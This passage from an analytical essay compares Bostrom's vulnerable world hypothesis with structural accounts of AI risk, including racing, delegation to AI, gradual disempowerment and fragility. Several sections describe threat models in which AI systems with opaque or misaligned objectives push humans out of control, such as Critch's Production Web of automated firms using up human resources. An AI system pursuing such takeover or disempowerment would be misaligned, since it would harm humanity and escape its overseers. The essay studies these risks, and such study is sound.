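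A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the finer distinctions that lawyers draw: intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence and true accident. The developer that cuts its tests looks reckless, because its managers know they are taking a chance. The lender may not even be negligent, since each step it takes could be sensible given everything its managers know. Racing and delegation therefore differ in blame even where their structural description is the same. Clarke later came to think that talk of structure mostly adds a confusing abstraction. He wrote that it was enough to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from a mixture of all three.

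Clarke and Whittlestone identified AI risks with structural causes as one group, and other risks that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war, as a second. Kilian's classification in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) includes a similar pair, which he calls antecedent structural causes and antecedent AI system causes, and adds "deleterious feedback loops".

Kilian's main example of a loop is the AI race. Companies hurry to stay ahead of one another, and governments that see AI as a national security issue put in public money, which speeds the companies up again. Between states, China's policy of merging civilian and military research deepened Western distrust. The United States then restricted exports of advanced chips, which in his view encouraged a black market and pushed China to develop its own chip industry faster.

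Kilian concedes that his classification has a "chicken-and-egg problem", because each kind of cause sets off the others. He also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which would make his third group, feedback loops, a property of the other two. For example, he puts the gradual handover of decisions to AI in the first group, but then describes how an AI system's past outputs become its new inputs and narrow people's choices further. The third group is still useful, because finding a loop gives an analyst a reason to expect the pressure to grow, which a list of causes does not.

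### Processes that carry on without any one firm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test is whether changing one agent would change the risk. When there is a feedback loop, the answer can depend on small details. Suppose 100 competing lenders differ in how many others must delegate before they do. The first will delegate whatever the others do, the second once one other lender has, the third once two have, and so on, so all 100 end up delegating. If the second lender instead waited for two others, only the first would delegate. A small change in one lender would prevent nearly all of the delegation, even though every lender is under competitive pressure. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point in 1978 about crowds that might riot.

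Now suppose that ten lenders would delegate regardless, and that of the other 90, the first would follow once one lender had delegated, the second once two had, and so on up to the 90th. No group of nine lenders could stop the spread by refusing to delegate, but some groups of ten could. Asking how many agents would have to change is therefore more informative than asking whether one would be enough.

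Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, calls processes of the second sort "robust agent-agnostic processes". In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that roles such as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

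Critch illustrates this with several versions of a story he calls the Production Web. In one, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in another they automate their engineers first. In a third, banks and regulators try harder to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends with a self-contained network of automated companies that uses up the farmland, water and oxygen people need to live.

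A control loop keeps the process on course. Competition removes slow producers, whoever they are, much as the group draws its straggler back. In the lender example, a firm that refuses to delegate stays as it is, but on Critch's account it would lose applicants until it delegated or closed. He says Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to such loops.

Critch then gives two explanations of the same catastrophe. The first, which is almost a paraphrase of Type-2b, is that many agents destroyed humanity by their combined behaviour, although none of them was mainly responsible. The second, a structural account, is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually shut people out. Critch thinks the two are compatible, as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are, but that they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving all the agents a strong aversion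 to harming people, and the second suggests reducing the competitive pressure. If he is right, neither explanation makes the other redundant.

However, these stories depend on more than competition. Critch also supposes that the companies' AI systems have opaque objectives that grew out of training for productivity and that nobody would have chosen. He does not explain why a company whose AI served its owners faithfully could not compete just as hard and give them the proceeds.

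### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to explain how people could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. Much of their argument rests on the fact that economies, cultures and states depend on people's participation, which is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen them run without it.

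Thousands of people grow, ship and brew coffee because customers have money to pay for it, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. Wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI did the work, income would by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and people would have less influence over what companies made.

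Companies would have several reasons to let this happen. Those that insisted on close human oversight could lose to competitors that did not. A trained AI system can be copied, while every new human expert needs years of training. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so human competence could decline before AI is good enough to replace it. At the lender, for example, few people would train as loan officers if they expected the job to disappear.

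States depend on people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar revenue, suggest what happens when that dependence weakens. They need less tax from their citizens, their citizens take less part in politics, and their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble them, and might also have AI police and soldiers that never refused an order.

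Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas used to need human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this safeguard will weaken once AI systems can produce and spread ideas among themselves.

Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, so a healthy state can't be relied on to restrain a bad economy, or a healthy culture to restrain a bad state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed their taxes.

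Gradual disempowerment explains some things that a sum of small harms does not. Type-2b requires each step to be slightly damaging, but in gradual disempowerment a step may do no damage at all, and may even bring better loans, lower taxes or shorter hospital queues. The steps could add up to a large measured benefit for years, because they weaken the reason institutions have to look after people, and nobody records that as a harm. People may also become less able to fix the problem as it grows. Herdsmen who notice that their pasture is failing can still agree to build a fence, but people who have lost their influence over the state can no longer make it act.

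A defender of the Type-2b reading could answer that the slight damage at each step is a small loss of human influence. That answer is fair, leaving aside whether the result would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But to recognize the damage at all, the defender would need Kulveit and colleagues' account of why influence depends on labour.

This is still mostly an argument about the future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, describes one way the process might begin with individuals. If people working with AI produced work that departed from human values but still outcompeted people working without it, a growing share of important work would move away from what people want. That is a hypothesis about competition, so evidence that some users defer to a chatbot would not establish it.

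### Who would lose power?

The researcher Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI, which does not pursue what people want it to, or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that people losing power to AI altogether after engineers have solved the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among humans.

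Davidson's economic argument is that people will still own things after wages have disappeared. AI systems could invest their owners' money for them, and if AI systems somehow earned an income of their own, governments could tax it. Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have to rely on it more. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can go on earning, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. These replies show how most people could become less secure, but not how the owners would lose out. Davidson had already accepted that ordinary people might lose out.

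Davidson expects people with money to keep deciding which cultural products sell. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what people want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing political debate in the United States. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems that produced the culture. Kulveit doubted that this would help much, since people already compete to produce clickbait and companies owned by shareholders would do the same with AI.

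The deepest dispute is about the state. Davidson can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control, especially if truthful AI advisers were warning them. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king no longer has much say in how they are set or spent. Another commenter objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

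Another *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author gave Davidson a better answer, suggesting that leaders might give up control knowingly. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleased afterwards. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who had accepted, and might need to accept too to survive. Davidson thought this still involved misalignment, since the leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, because even a leader with a faithful AI may have to choose between keeping power now and keeping it later. How steep that trade-off would be remains in dispute, and neither of them had evidence about it.

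Davidson also thinks people can wait to address a gradual problem, because they will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. Waiting works only if the harm becomes visible while people still have enough influence to respond. Kulveit and colleagues think it may not, because economic growth could hide the harm for a long time.

Davidson constructed a version that he found coherent. In it, about twenty companies and several rival blocs of states sell AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. People who use it gain an advantage over those who do not, and come to believe whatever justifies using it. He still thought this unlikely, but found it more convincing than he had expected.

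The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. In these scenarios, people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although past technologies have provoked resistance and political conflict. Fear of AI could itself change events, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run on it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances, but mainly to explain how they could fail. The drop in firms' trust in AI agents in VentureBeat's surveys is at least consistent with Jedlička's view that such trends can reverse. His objection applies equally to the lender example, in which no lender ever rehires its loan officers.

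### How likely, and how bad

People can take a structural view of almost any risk, so after calling one structural they still have to find out which incentives matter and how strong they are. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It turns Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test into a definition, so that a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented it. The company considers this a much bigger category than the others, and one in which each risk often needs "a bespoke approach". It also thinks an AI developer can do less about structural risks, because they often call for new norms or institutions. Its strategy therefore concentrates on misuse and misalignment, though it expects some of the same technical work to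 help with structural risks.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, lists "systemic risks" alongside malicious use and malfunctions. It places effects on labour markets and human autonomy under systemic risks, and loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions. Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly under either heading, because people would lose control partly through losing their jobs and their habit of deciding for themselves, and every AI system might be working as intended.

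The structural view also has no built-in measure of probability or severity. The same competitive pressure could produce a slightly worse loan market or human extinction, and the incentives might look much the same in both cases. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Davidson accepts many of the same mechanisms but thinks the danger is far smaller. They disagree about how strong the pressures will be and how well people will coordinate against them, and the structural account doesn't settle either question. Kulveit and colleagues say the tipping points beyond which people would lose critical influence still need research.

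## The case that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds something

Bostrom offers his hypothesis and his types of vulnerability as a way to notice considerations about humanity's situation that people might otherwise overlook, and he does not set out to prove the hypothesis. He says these considerations need further analysis and weighing against others before they can support any definite policy. The hypothesis could help people notice them even if economists and political scientists already had all its parts, as long as they rarely put the parts together.

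A defender could point to five possible additions. The hypothesis is a prediction. It treats technology as the variable, even where people's incentives stay the same. It sets a threshold for how bad the outcome must be. It gives people a reason to build institutions before they can see the danger, and it traces very different dangers to the same weakness in global governance. Each of these is new only if neither the economics of collective action nor the structural perspective already includes it.

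### A claim that could be false

The vulnerable world hypothesis could turn out to be false. By contrast, the threshold game leaves open whether anyone will ever invent a technology with ruinous payoffs, and an analyst who looks for structural causes and finds none in one case can keep looking for them in others.

Bostrom's warning of doom depends on two conditions, that technology keeps developing and that the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. A period of vulnerability ends if someone invents affordable protection, and people can stabilize a vulnerable world by changing how they govern it.

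The idea is much older than Bostrom's paper. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell asked the House of Lords in 1945 whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction". He saw a real probability that cities throughout the civilized world would be ruined unless nations abolished war. Russell was speaking about nuclear weapons, while Bostrom's claim covers all technology, and he defines both the world order and the disaster it refers to.

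Writers on AI have also made conditional claims. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that if AI keeps improving and people give very advanced systems broad permissions in high-stakes work, society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger one, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds only a small minority of pathways in which this never happens while the system is in service. The argument about gradual disempowerment is also a claim about outcomes.

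Bostrom is therefore not the only one to make such claims. They all need premises about what the technology will be able to do and what people will let it do, and Bostrom at least states his openly in the vulnerable world hypothesis.

It is less clear what would count as evidence for or against the vulnerable world hypothesis. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, proposed a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023). According to this rival, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Someone who puts the chance of such capabilities at 30 per cent accepts neither hypothesis, and Nielsen thinks there is a continuum of positions between the two.

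He also doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way. If someone invented a cheap technology that wiped out humanity, that would count against a friendly world, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also covers all possible future technologies, and people will only ever explore a tiny fraction of them.

Nielsen imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium, each grain protected by a thin layer of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would have no experience of fire and no reason to fear it. Once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sand alight. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire could spread across the planet. Nielsen has not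 done the detailed calculations, but the example doesn't depend on them. It shows that a long history without disaster is weak evidence of safety when people are still learning new things, though it gives no reason to think Earth is like that planet.

By 2026, Nielsen had come to think it was a mistake to ask whether the hypothesis is true or false. In *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), he prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not have driven humanity extinct. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining that threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller actors.

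This question suits AI better because researchers can ask it again every year as firms delegate more or the gap between rival developers narrows. But it also makes the hypothesis less distinctive, because risk analysts already try to estimate how likely disasters are and what would make them less likely without a special hypothesis.

### The same behaviour with worse consequences

Bostrom's "worse global warming" example makes the climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases but leaves people's reasons to drive, farm and heat their homes as they are. The forecasts he cites for the real climate are typically for 3 to 4.5 degrees of warming by 2100 if nobody does anything significant about emissions. In his example, the same behaviour could destroy civilization.

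Bostrom mentions other changes that would make matters worse, such as more abundant fossil fuels or more expensive clean energy. These would work by changing people's incentives, so they are less useful for distinguishing his hypothesis from the economist's account. He also has to assume that people could not cool the planet artificially.

Bostrom admits that the example is far-fetched. The air held about ten times as much carbon dioxide in the Cambrian period as it does now, so complex life might never have evolved on a planet with such a sensitive climate. His less far-fetched example uses chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer. They are also powerful greenhouse gases and hardly occur in nature. He imagines that industry had found far more uses for them, and that their effect on the climate had been dramatic but delayed. Manufacturers could then have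 done great harm before anyone noticed.

In the threshold game, an economist can easily describe a more sensitive climate as a larger loss *L* or a lower threshold, with the private gain *b* unchanged. The game also shows why people might not respond to the change. If each of the 10,000 lenders lost 100 units in the disaster instead of 20, the expected loss from delegating would rise from 0.16 units to only 0.8, less than the gain of 1. All 10,000 would still delegate, and each would end up 99 units worse off instead of 19.

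For delegation, the counterpart of climate sensitivity is how easily people can take a decision back from AI. Suppose 100 lenders each gain 5 units by letting AI approve their loans. Then a flaw in the systems causes a crisis across the loan market, which costs every lender 1 unit a month until enough people are judging loans again. If new staff can learn the work from a manual in two months, each lender loses 2 units and is still 3 units better off. If the work takes three years to learn, each loses 36 units and ends up 31 units worse off. If people can learn it only from experienced loan officers, and the last one has retired, nobody knows when the crisis will end.

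The lenders' incentives are almost the same in each version, because delegating saves them the same amount and no single lender has much effect on how soon the market recovers. The versions differ in how people acquire a skill. A market crisis would be far from civilizational devastation, but the same reasoning applies to power grids, hospitals and food distribution, where a failure that lasted years could kill a great many people.

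A lender may not need people to take decisions back from a flawed AI, since it could switch to another company's AI. Whether that worked would depend mainly on whether the second system had the same flaw.

The structural perspective covers part of this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology opens up new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes it harder to tell attackers from defenders. These questions are mostly about how technology changes the situation in which people choose. But in "worse global warming", people's situation looks the same to them as before. An analyst who looked only for stronger pressures would find no difference between a world where delegation is a damaging mistake and one where it is fatal.

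Economists have also treated technology as the variable. Bostrom cites a 2016 paper by Charles Jones on how a rational planner would balance growth against safety when some inventions may shorten lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the value of scientific progress, assuming that a "time of perils" begins on a certain date. In a harsher version, the danger begins almost at once, and pausing science delays it by one period. This change makes little difference to the overall results.

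Climate economists go further, because they study dangerous thresholds together with failures to cooperate. In 2009, Martin Weitzman argued that a small chance of extremely high climate sensitivity could matter more to a cost-benefit analysis than the most likely outcome. Other economists have built tipping points into their models and calculated the cost of delaying emissions cuts. Outside economics, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) connects tipping points with the study of global catastrophe.

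Bostrom's thought experiment tells a climate economist little that is new. It is more useful to someone who compares AI developers' payoffs, because it gives them a reason to ask how the same choices might become more dangerous while the payoffs hardly change.

### What the urn hides

Bostrom's urn is memorable, but it suggests that inventions arrive one at a time and at random, each with a colour that nobody can predict or change. He concedes that this cannot be right if people can use differential technological development to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. If every colour were a surprise, nobody would know which technologies to slow down.

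Bostrom therefore adds details to his metaphor of inventions as balls drawn from an urn. The balls might have textures that hint at their colours. Elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn might be a long tube, because people must make certain inventions before they can reach others. Many people would be reaching into it at once, seeking money, fame and citations. These details make the metaphor more realistic, but they also weaken its suggestion that people can only keep drawing and hope.

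The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom should have gone further. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that it makes more sense to steer invention at its source than to wait for a dangerous technology and then police its use. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance and mark the dangerous ones. The map can be rough, just as a good mechanic can find a fault in a car with tens of thousands of parts by knowing roughly which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail.

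Ćirković is a little unfair in saying that Bostrom hardly ever departs from the picture of random draws, since differential development already requires some foresight. He also raises a difficulty for his own proposal. The greatest threats may come from how a technology affects society, and these effects may be very hard to predict. Delegation is an example. A map of inventions might have shown software that sorts loan applications as a harmless office tool, but the danger depends on how many lenders use it, what they let it decide and whether they keep staff who can do the work without it.

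The colour of a ball can also change after someone has drawn it. Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building regulations. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, according to *Which Future?*. How dangerous a technology is therefore depends on the other technologies and institutions that exist alongside it. An AI system that would be safe in a firm with experienced staff and good monitoring could be dangerous in one that had dismissed its staff and auditors.

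Nielsen adds that people will never invent most of the technologies that are possible, so institutions can affect which ones they do invent. This challenges the formal hypothesis as well as the urn metaphor. Even if some possible technology would devastate civilization, it does not follow that people "will at some point" attain it. They might develop other technologies instead, or have protection ready first. A defender of the hypothesis needs some reason to think neither would happen, such as the commercial and military rewards for exploring wherever the gains look largest.

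AI may also speed up draws from the urn. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would confer and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than an AI that escapes human control. If so, a race between AI developers could expose civilization to dangers in biology or chemistry that the developers had never considered. An economist could count this as another externality, but would have to look beyond the AI industry to identify it.

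### Why the bar is so high

Bostrom needs a minimum level of harm because he is asking whether the harm could justify drastic changes in governance. He thinks that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Economists do not need such a minimum, because they can weigh a harm of any size against the cost of its remedy.

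The structural perspective has nothing comparable. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would be vague. Even with sharp boundaries, such a category would group risks by cause rather than severity.

But Bostrom's criteria exclude much that most people would want to prevent. If a failure of widely used AI systems cut world GDP by a fifth for three years, the loss would exceed his estimate for the Great Depression but fall far short of his threshold, a drop of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. He also requires devastation to be "extremely likely". A technology with a 10 per cent chance of killing 15 per cent of the world's people would not meet that condition, although the expected number of deaths would be about 120 million.

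The bar therefore adds something, but its contribution is narrow. It helps with a particular argument about how much power people should give their governments, and that argument also depends on milder measures being inadequate. The bar would be a poor guide to when AI risks deserve attention.

### Building institutions before the danger is visible

If no vulnerability appears, governments that waited will have avoided a serious mistake, so someone who accepts everything so far could still prefer to wait. Bostrom replies that if one does appear, it may be too late to deal with it, because the preparations may take longer than the warning allows. If a treaty takes fifteen years to put into effect and people can see the danger clearly only five years ahead, governments have to start ten years before the danger is clear.

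Treaties are slow because diplomats have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up a body to carry them out. One country may hold out for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom thinks the time between everyone seeing the danger and the last moment for action could be short. Some might not even see the danger until after that moment, if people can plausibly deny it or if officials can't explain it without telling others how to cause it.

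Bostrom's main historical evidence is the Cold War. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet after decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. He estimates that countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. An optimist could say the danger was not great enough to force an agreement, but Bostrom answers that a worse technology might also give states stronger reasons to refuse one. He mentions the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, as a success. A few cases with different outcomes cannot show how long an agreement on AI would take.

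AI could make the mismatch worse. Nielsen expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of new threats, but many defences require whole societies to coordinate, which they can do only as fast as their institutions change. With racing, societies might get no more warning than the time between two generations of models. Delegation to AI is slower, but people may not recognize it as a danger while it saves them money.

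The structural perspective already includes much of this argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended working on norms and institutions for AI "at a time of relative calm and stability", before governments have to decide what to do while still working out how to deliberate. For an agreement to work, countries must define the problem in roughly the same way, agree on where to draw lines, and be able to detect and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were also somewhat more hopeful than Bostrom, and cited the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases where states had held off the dangers of new technologies, at least for a while.

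In related work, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an action is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the option of not taking it has value. A lender that keeps some of its loan officers is paying for such an option. But the same reasoning gives governments a reason to hesitate before creating powerful institutions that would be hard to abolish.

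Bostrom adds more general advice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to prepare for dangers from AI, a technology that was already known. Bostrom argues that the world may need a general capacity to deal with dangers nobody has identified, because the next danger could come from anywhere and leave little time to respond. This conclusion depends more heavily than the others on the hypothesis being true.

### A common weakness

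Bostrom attributes humanity's vulnerability to two gaps, one in preventive policing and one in global governance, that help define the semi-anarchic default condition. Bioterrorism, nuclear arms races, extreme warming and a race to build superintelligence seem to be separate problems that need different experts. If the two gaps are a common cause of these problems, narrowing the gaps could reduce several dangers at once, including some that nobody has thought of.

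This would be an important addition, but the unity is only partial. Better policing would help against a lone terrorist but do little to stop two states from racing. Bostrom warns that stronger domestic control could even make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Neither gap explains a Type-0 disaster, which results from bad luck. The lenders might not need a change in the world order either, if a national regulator could require them all to keep enough trained staff.

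Political scientists are also familiar with the gap at the international level. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that countries can change dangerous incentives at home through legislatures, agencies and courts, but that no overarching authority exists to do the same between countries.

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one expert called weak governance a direct cause of other AI risks, especially racing and unsafe deployment. Another thought firms that lobby against regulation should bear far more responsibility as a result. These are individual comments rather than findings, but together they describe a loop in which weak rules permit a race and the racers help keep the rules weak. If that is right, weak governance is partly a result of the competition that Bostrom wants it to explain, and the structural perspective describes the relationship better.

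### Danger without a dangerous invention

David Manheim raises a more fundamental challenge in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He argues that civilization could collapse from white and grey balls alone, without anyone drawing a black one. As people add useful technologies that depend on one another, civilization may become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

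He begins with a system that needs all of its *N* components, where component *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ in a given year. The chance that the system fails that year is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). With 100 components that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing, it is about 63 per cent. Engineers can make failure much less likely by building in spare capacity, as they did with computer networks, but they do so mainly for the failures they expect.

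Manheim gives the example of farming. An old family farm needed a family, draft animals and a blacksmith, and could often borrow from neighbours if something went wrong. A modern one may need satellites, specialized computer chips and software on distant servers. Farmers also lose the ability to go back, because they scrap old equipment and the workers who knew the old methods retire. Lenders that dismiss their loan officers could lose that ability too.

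Separate failures would rarely destroy a civilization, so his argument also depends on many systems failing together. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but they didn't discover that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory until the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut it down. A hundred lenders might likewise buy software from twenty companies without realizing that all twenty built it on the same AI model.

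Trying to prevent failures can make the eventual collapse worse. If firms invest moderately in safety, failures become rarer, and people keep adding connections for longer before a failure prompts them to stop. Manheim also thinks firms will invest too little, because the most a firm can lose is its own existence, however much its failure harms everyone else. Resilience is therefore a public good, and he compares the problem to Bostrom's climate example.

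Manheim lists assumptions that, if false, would refute his hypothesis. Fragility must keep increasing in at least one critical system, such as farming or communications. People must not become so rich that they can easily afford spare capacity, and some failures must remain hard to foresee. AI could make failures easier to foresee by finding hidden weaknesses, or harder to foresee by creating new ones.

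Manheim presents his idea as an addition to Bostrom's, and the formal hypothesis can include it, because the "set of capabilities" that makes devastation likely could be the whole of modern technology. But the hypothesis then gives less guidance about which inventions to examine. Manheim's explanation of the danger also relies on incentives, public goods and connected systems, which economists and analysts of structural risk already study.

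His remedies also fit less well with the idea of a common weakness. He thinks global governance and limits on technology could plausibly reduce the danger, but that better policing and making people's motives more alike would not. He would put more money into technologies that make systems resilient. In lending, that might mean keeping some staff who regularly judge loans without AI and ensuring that competing lenders do not all depend on the same model.

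## Whether sorting AI risks into types is informative

Bostrom classifies AI racing in two sentences of an endnote. He writes that a race to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could force a leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks. He calls this a real-world version of Type-2a. His main example of that type is a nuclear first strike, but unlike a state that strikes first, a developer that launches too early does not want to hurt anyone.

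People learn something new about AI from the types only if racing belongs under Type-2a and delegation under Type-2b for a reason that matters to someone deciding what to do.

### Type-2a without any intention to harm

Bostrom reasons from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test confirmed this in 1945. In 1954, scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. They expected about 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in it would react. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere and scientists had made their mistake in that earlier calculation. He calls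 this imagined disaster "Castle Bravissimo".

Bostrom then supposes that careful calculations had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world. They might have gone ahead with the test so that Nazi Germany would not be the only country with nuclear weapons. If the atmosphere had then burned, it would have been an accident, but their rivalry would have given them a reason to risk it. Bostrom therefore counts this version as Type-2a and treats the risk that the actors impose on everyone else as the harm.

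Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI research scientist Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Such a fear can have this effect even when it is mistaken. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggesting that the possibility of a runaway reaction may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb.

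The 1 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that devastation becomes extremely likely. A single release with a 1 per cent chance of disaster would leave civilization intact 99 times out of 100, but a race may involve many releases. If each of 300 releases carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 95 per cent. A race to superintelligence therefore makes the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense only if each release is very dangerous or there are very many releases.

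Type-2a covers dangers that have little in common apart from who causes them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, set off a war or lose control of the AI. War could start much as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario if AI exposed a country's nuclear forces, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared, or made an impenetrable missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent both, but Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

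Losing control of the AI is more like "Castle Bravissimo", because a government would be risking disaster rather than ordering an attack. A state could make a first strike less tempting to its enemy by hiding its submarines better, but that would not help keep AI under human control. A government that knows both dangers are Type-2a knows whose behaviour has to change, but not what to do about the technology.

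### Bad luck or a failure to coordinate

Bostrom separates Type-0 from Type-2a by asking whether the key actors would have gone ahead even if they could have coordinated. Suppose developers can release a new generation of models now or spend ten more weeks on tests, which would find and remove any danger. The industry as a whole would lose 5 units by waiting and 1,000 in a disaster. Developers who decided together would wait if they put the chance of disaster above 0.5 per cent, since the expected loss from releasing now would then be more than 5 units.

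Suppose the true chance of disaster is 2 per cent. Developers who believe it is 0.1 per cent would release the models even if they all decided together, so a disaster would be Type-0. Developers who know it is 2 per cent would wait if they decided together. If they release the models anyway because each expects the others to, a disaster would be Type-2a.

The test is harder to apply when the race itself causes the mistake. The developer in the opening example stopped its tests early because a rival was close. Suppose that a test planned for the eighth week would have revealed a fatal flaw, and that without it the managers believe the model is harmless. If they and their rivals could coordinate only on the day of the release, they would still release the model, which points to Type-0. If they had been able to coordinate from the start, they would have finished the tests and found the flaw,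 which points to Type-2a.

Bostrom doesn't specify when the imagined coordination begins. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a reason to assume it begins before release day. It treats unsafe development races as a social condition that worsens several other risks, including the risk that developers won't recognize that a very powerful AI is misaligned. If rushing makes developers overlook dangers, an analyst who takes their beliefs on release day as given will blame bad luck for mistakes that competition caused.

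Bostrom admits that even "surprising strangelets", which he chose as a cleaner example of Type-0, is not entirely free of coordination problems. The officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity and less about safety than taxpayers do. Countries may also build accelerators to compete for prestige.

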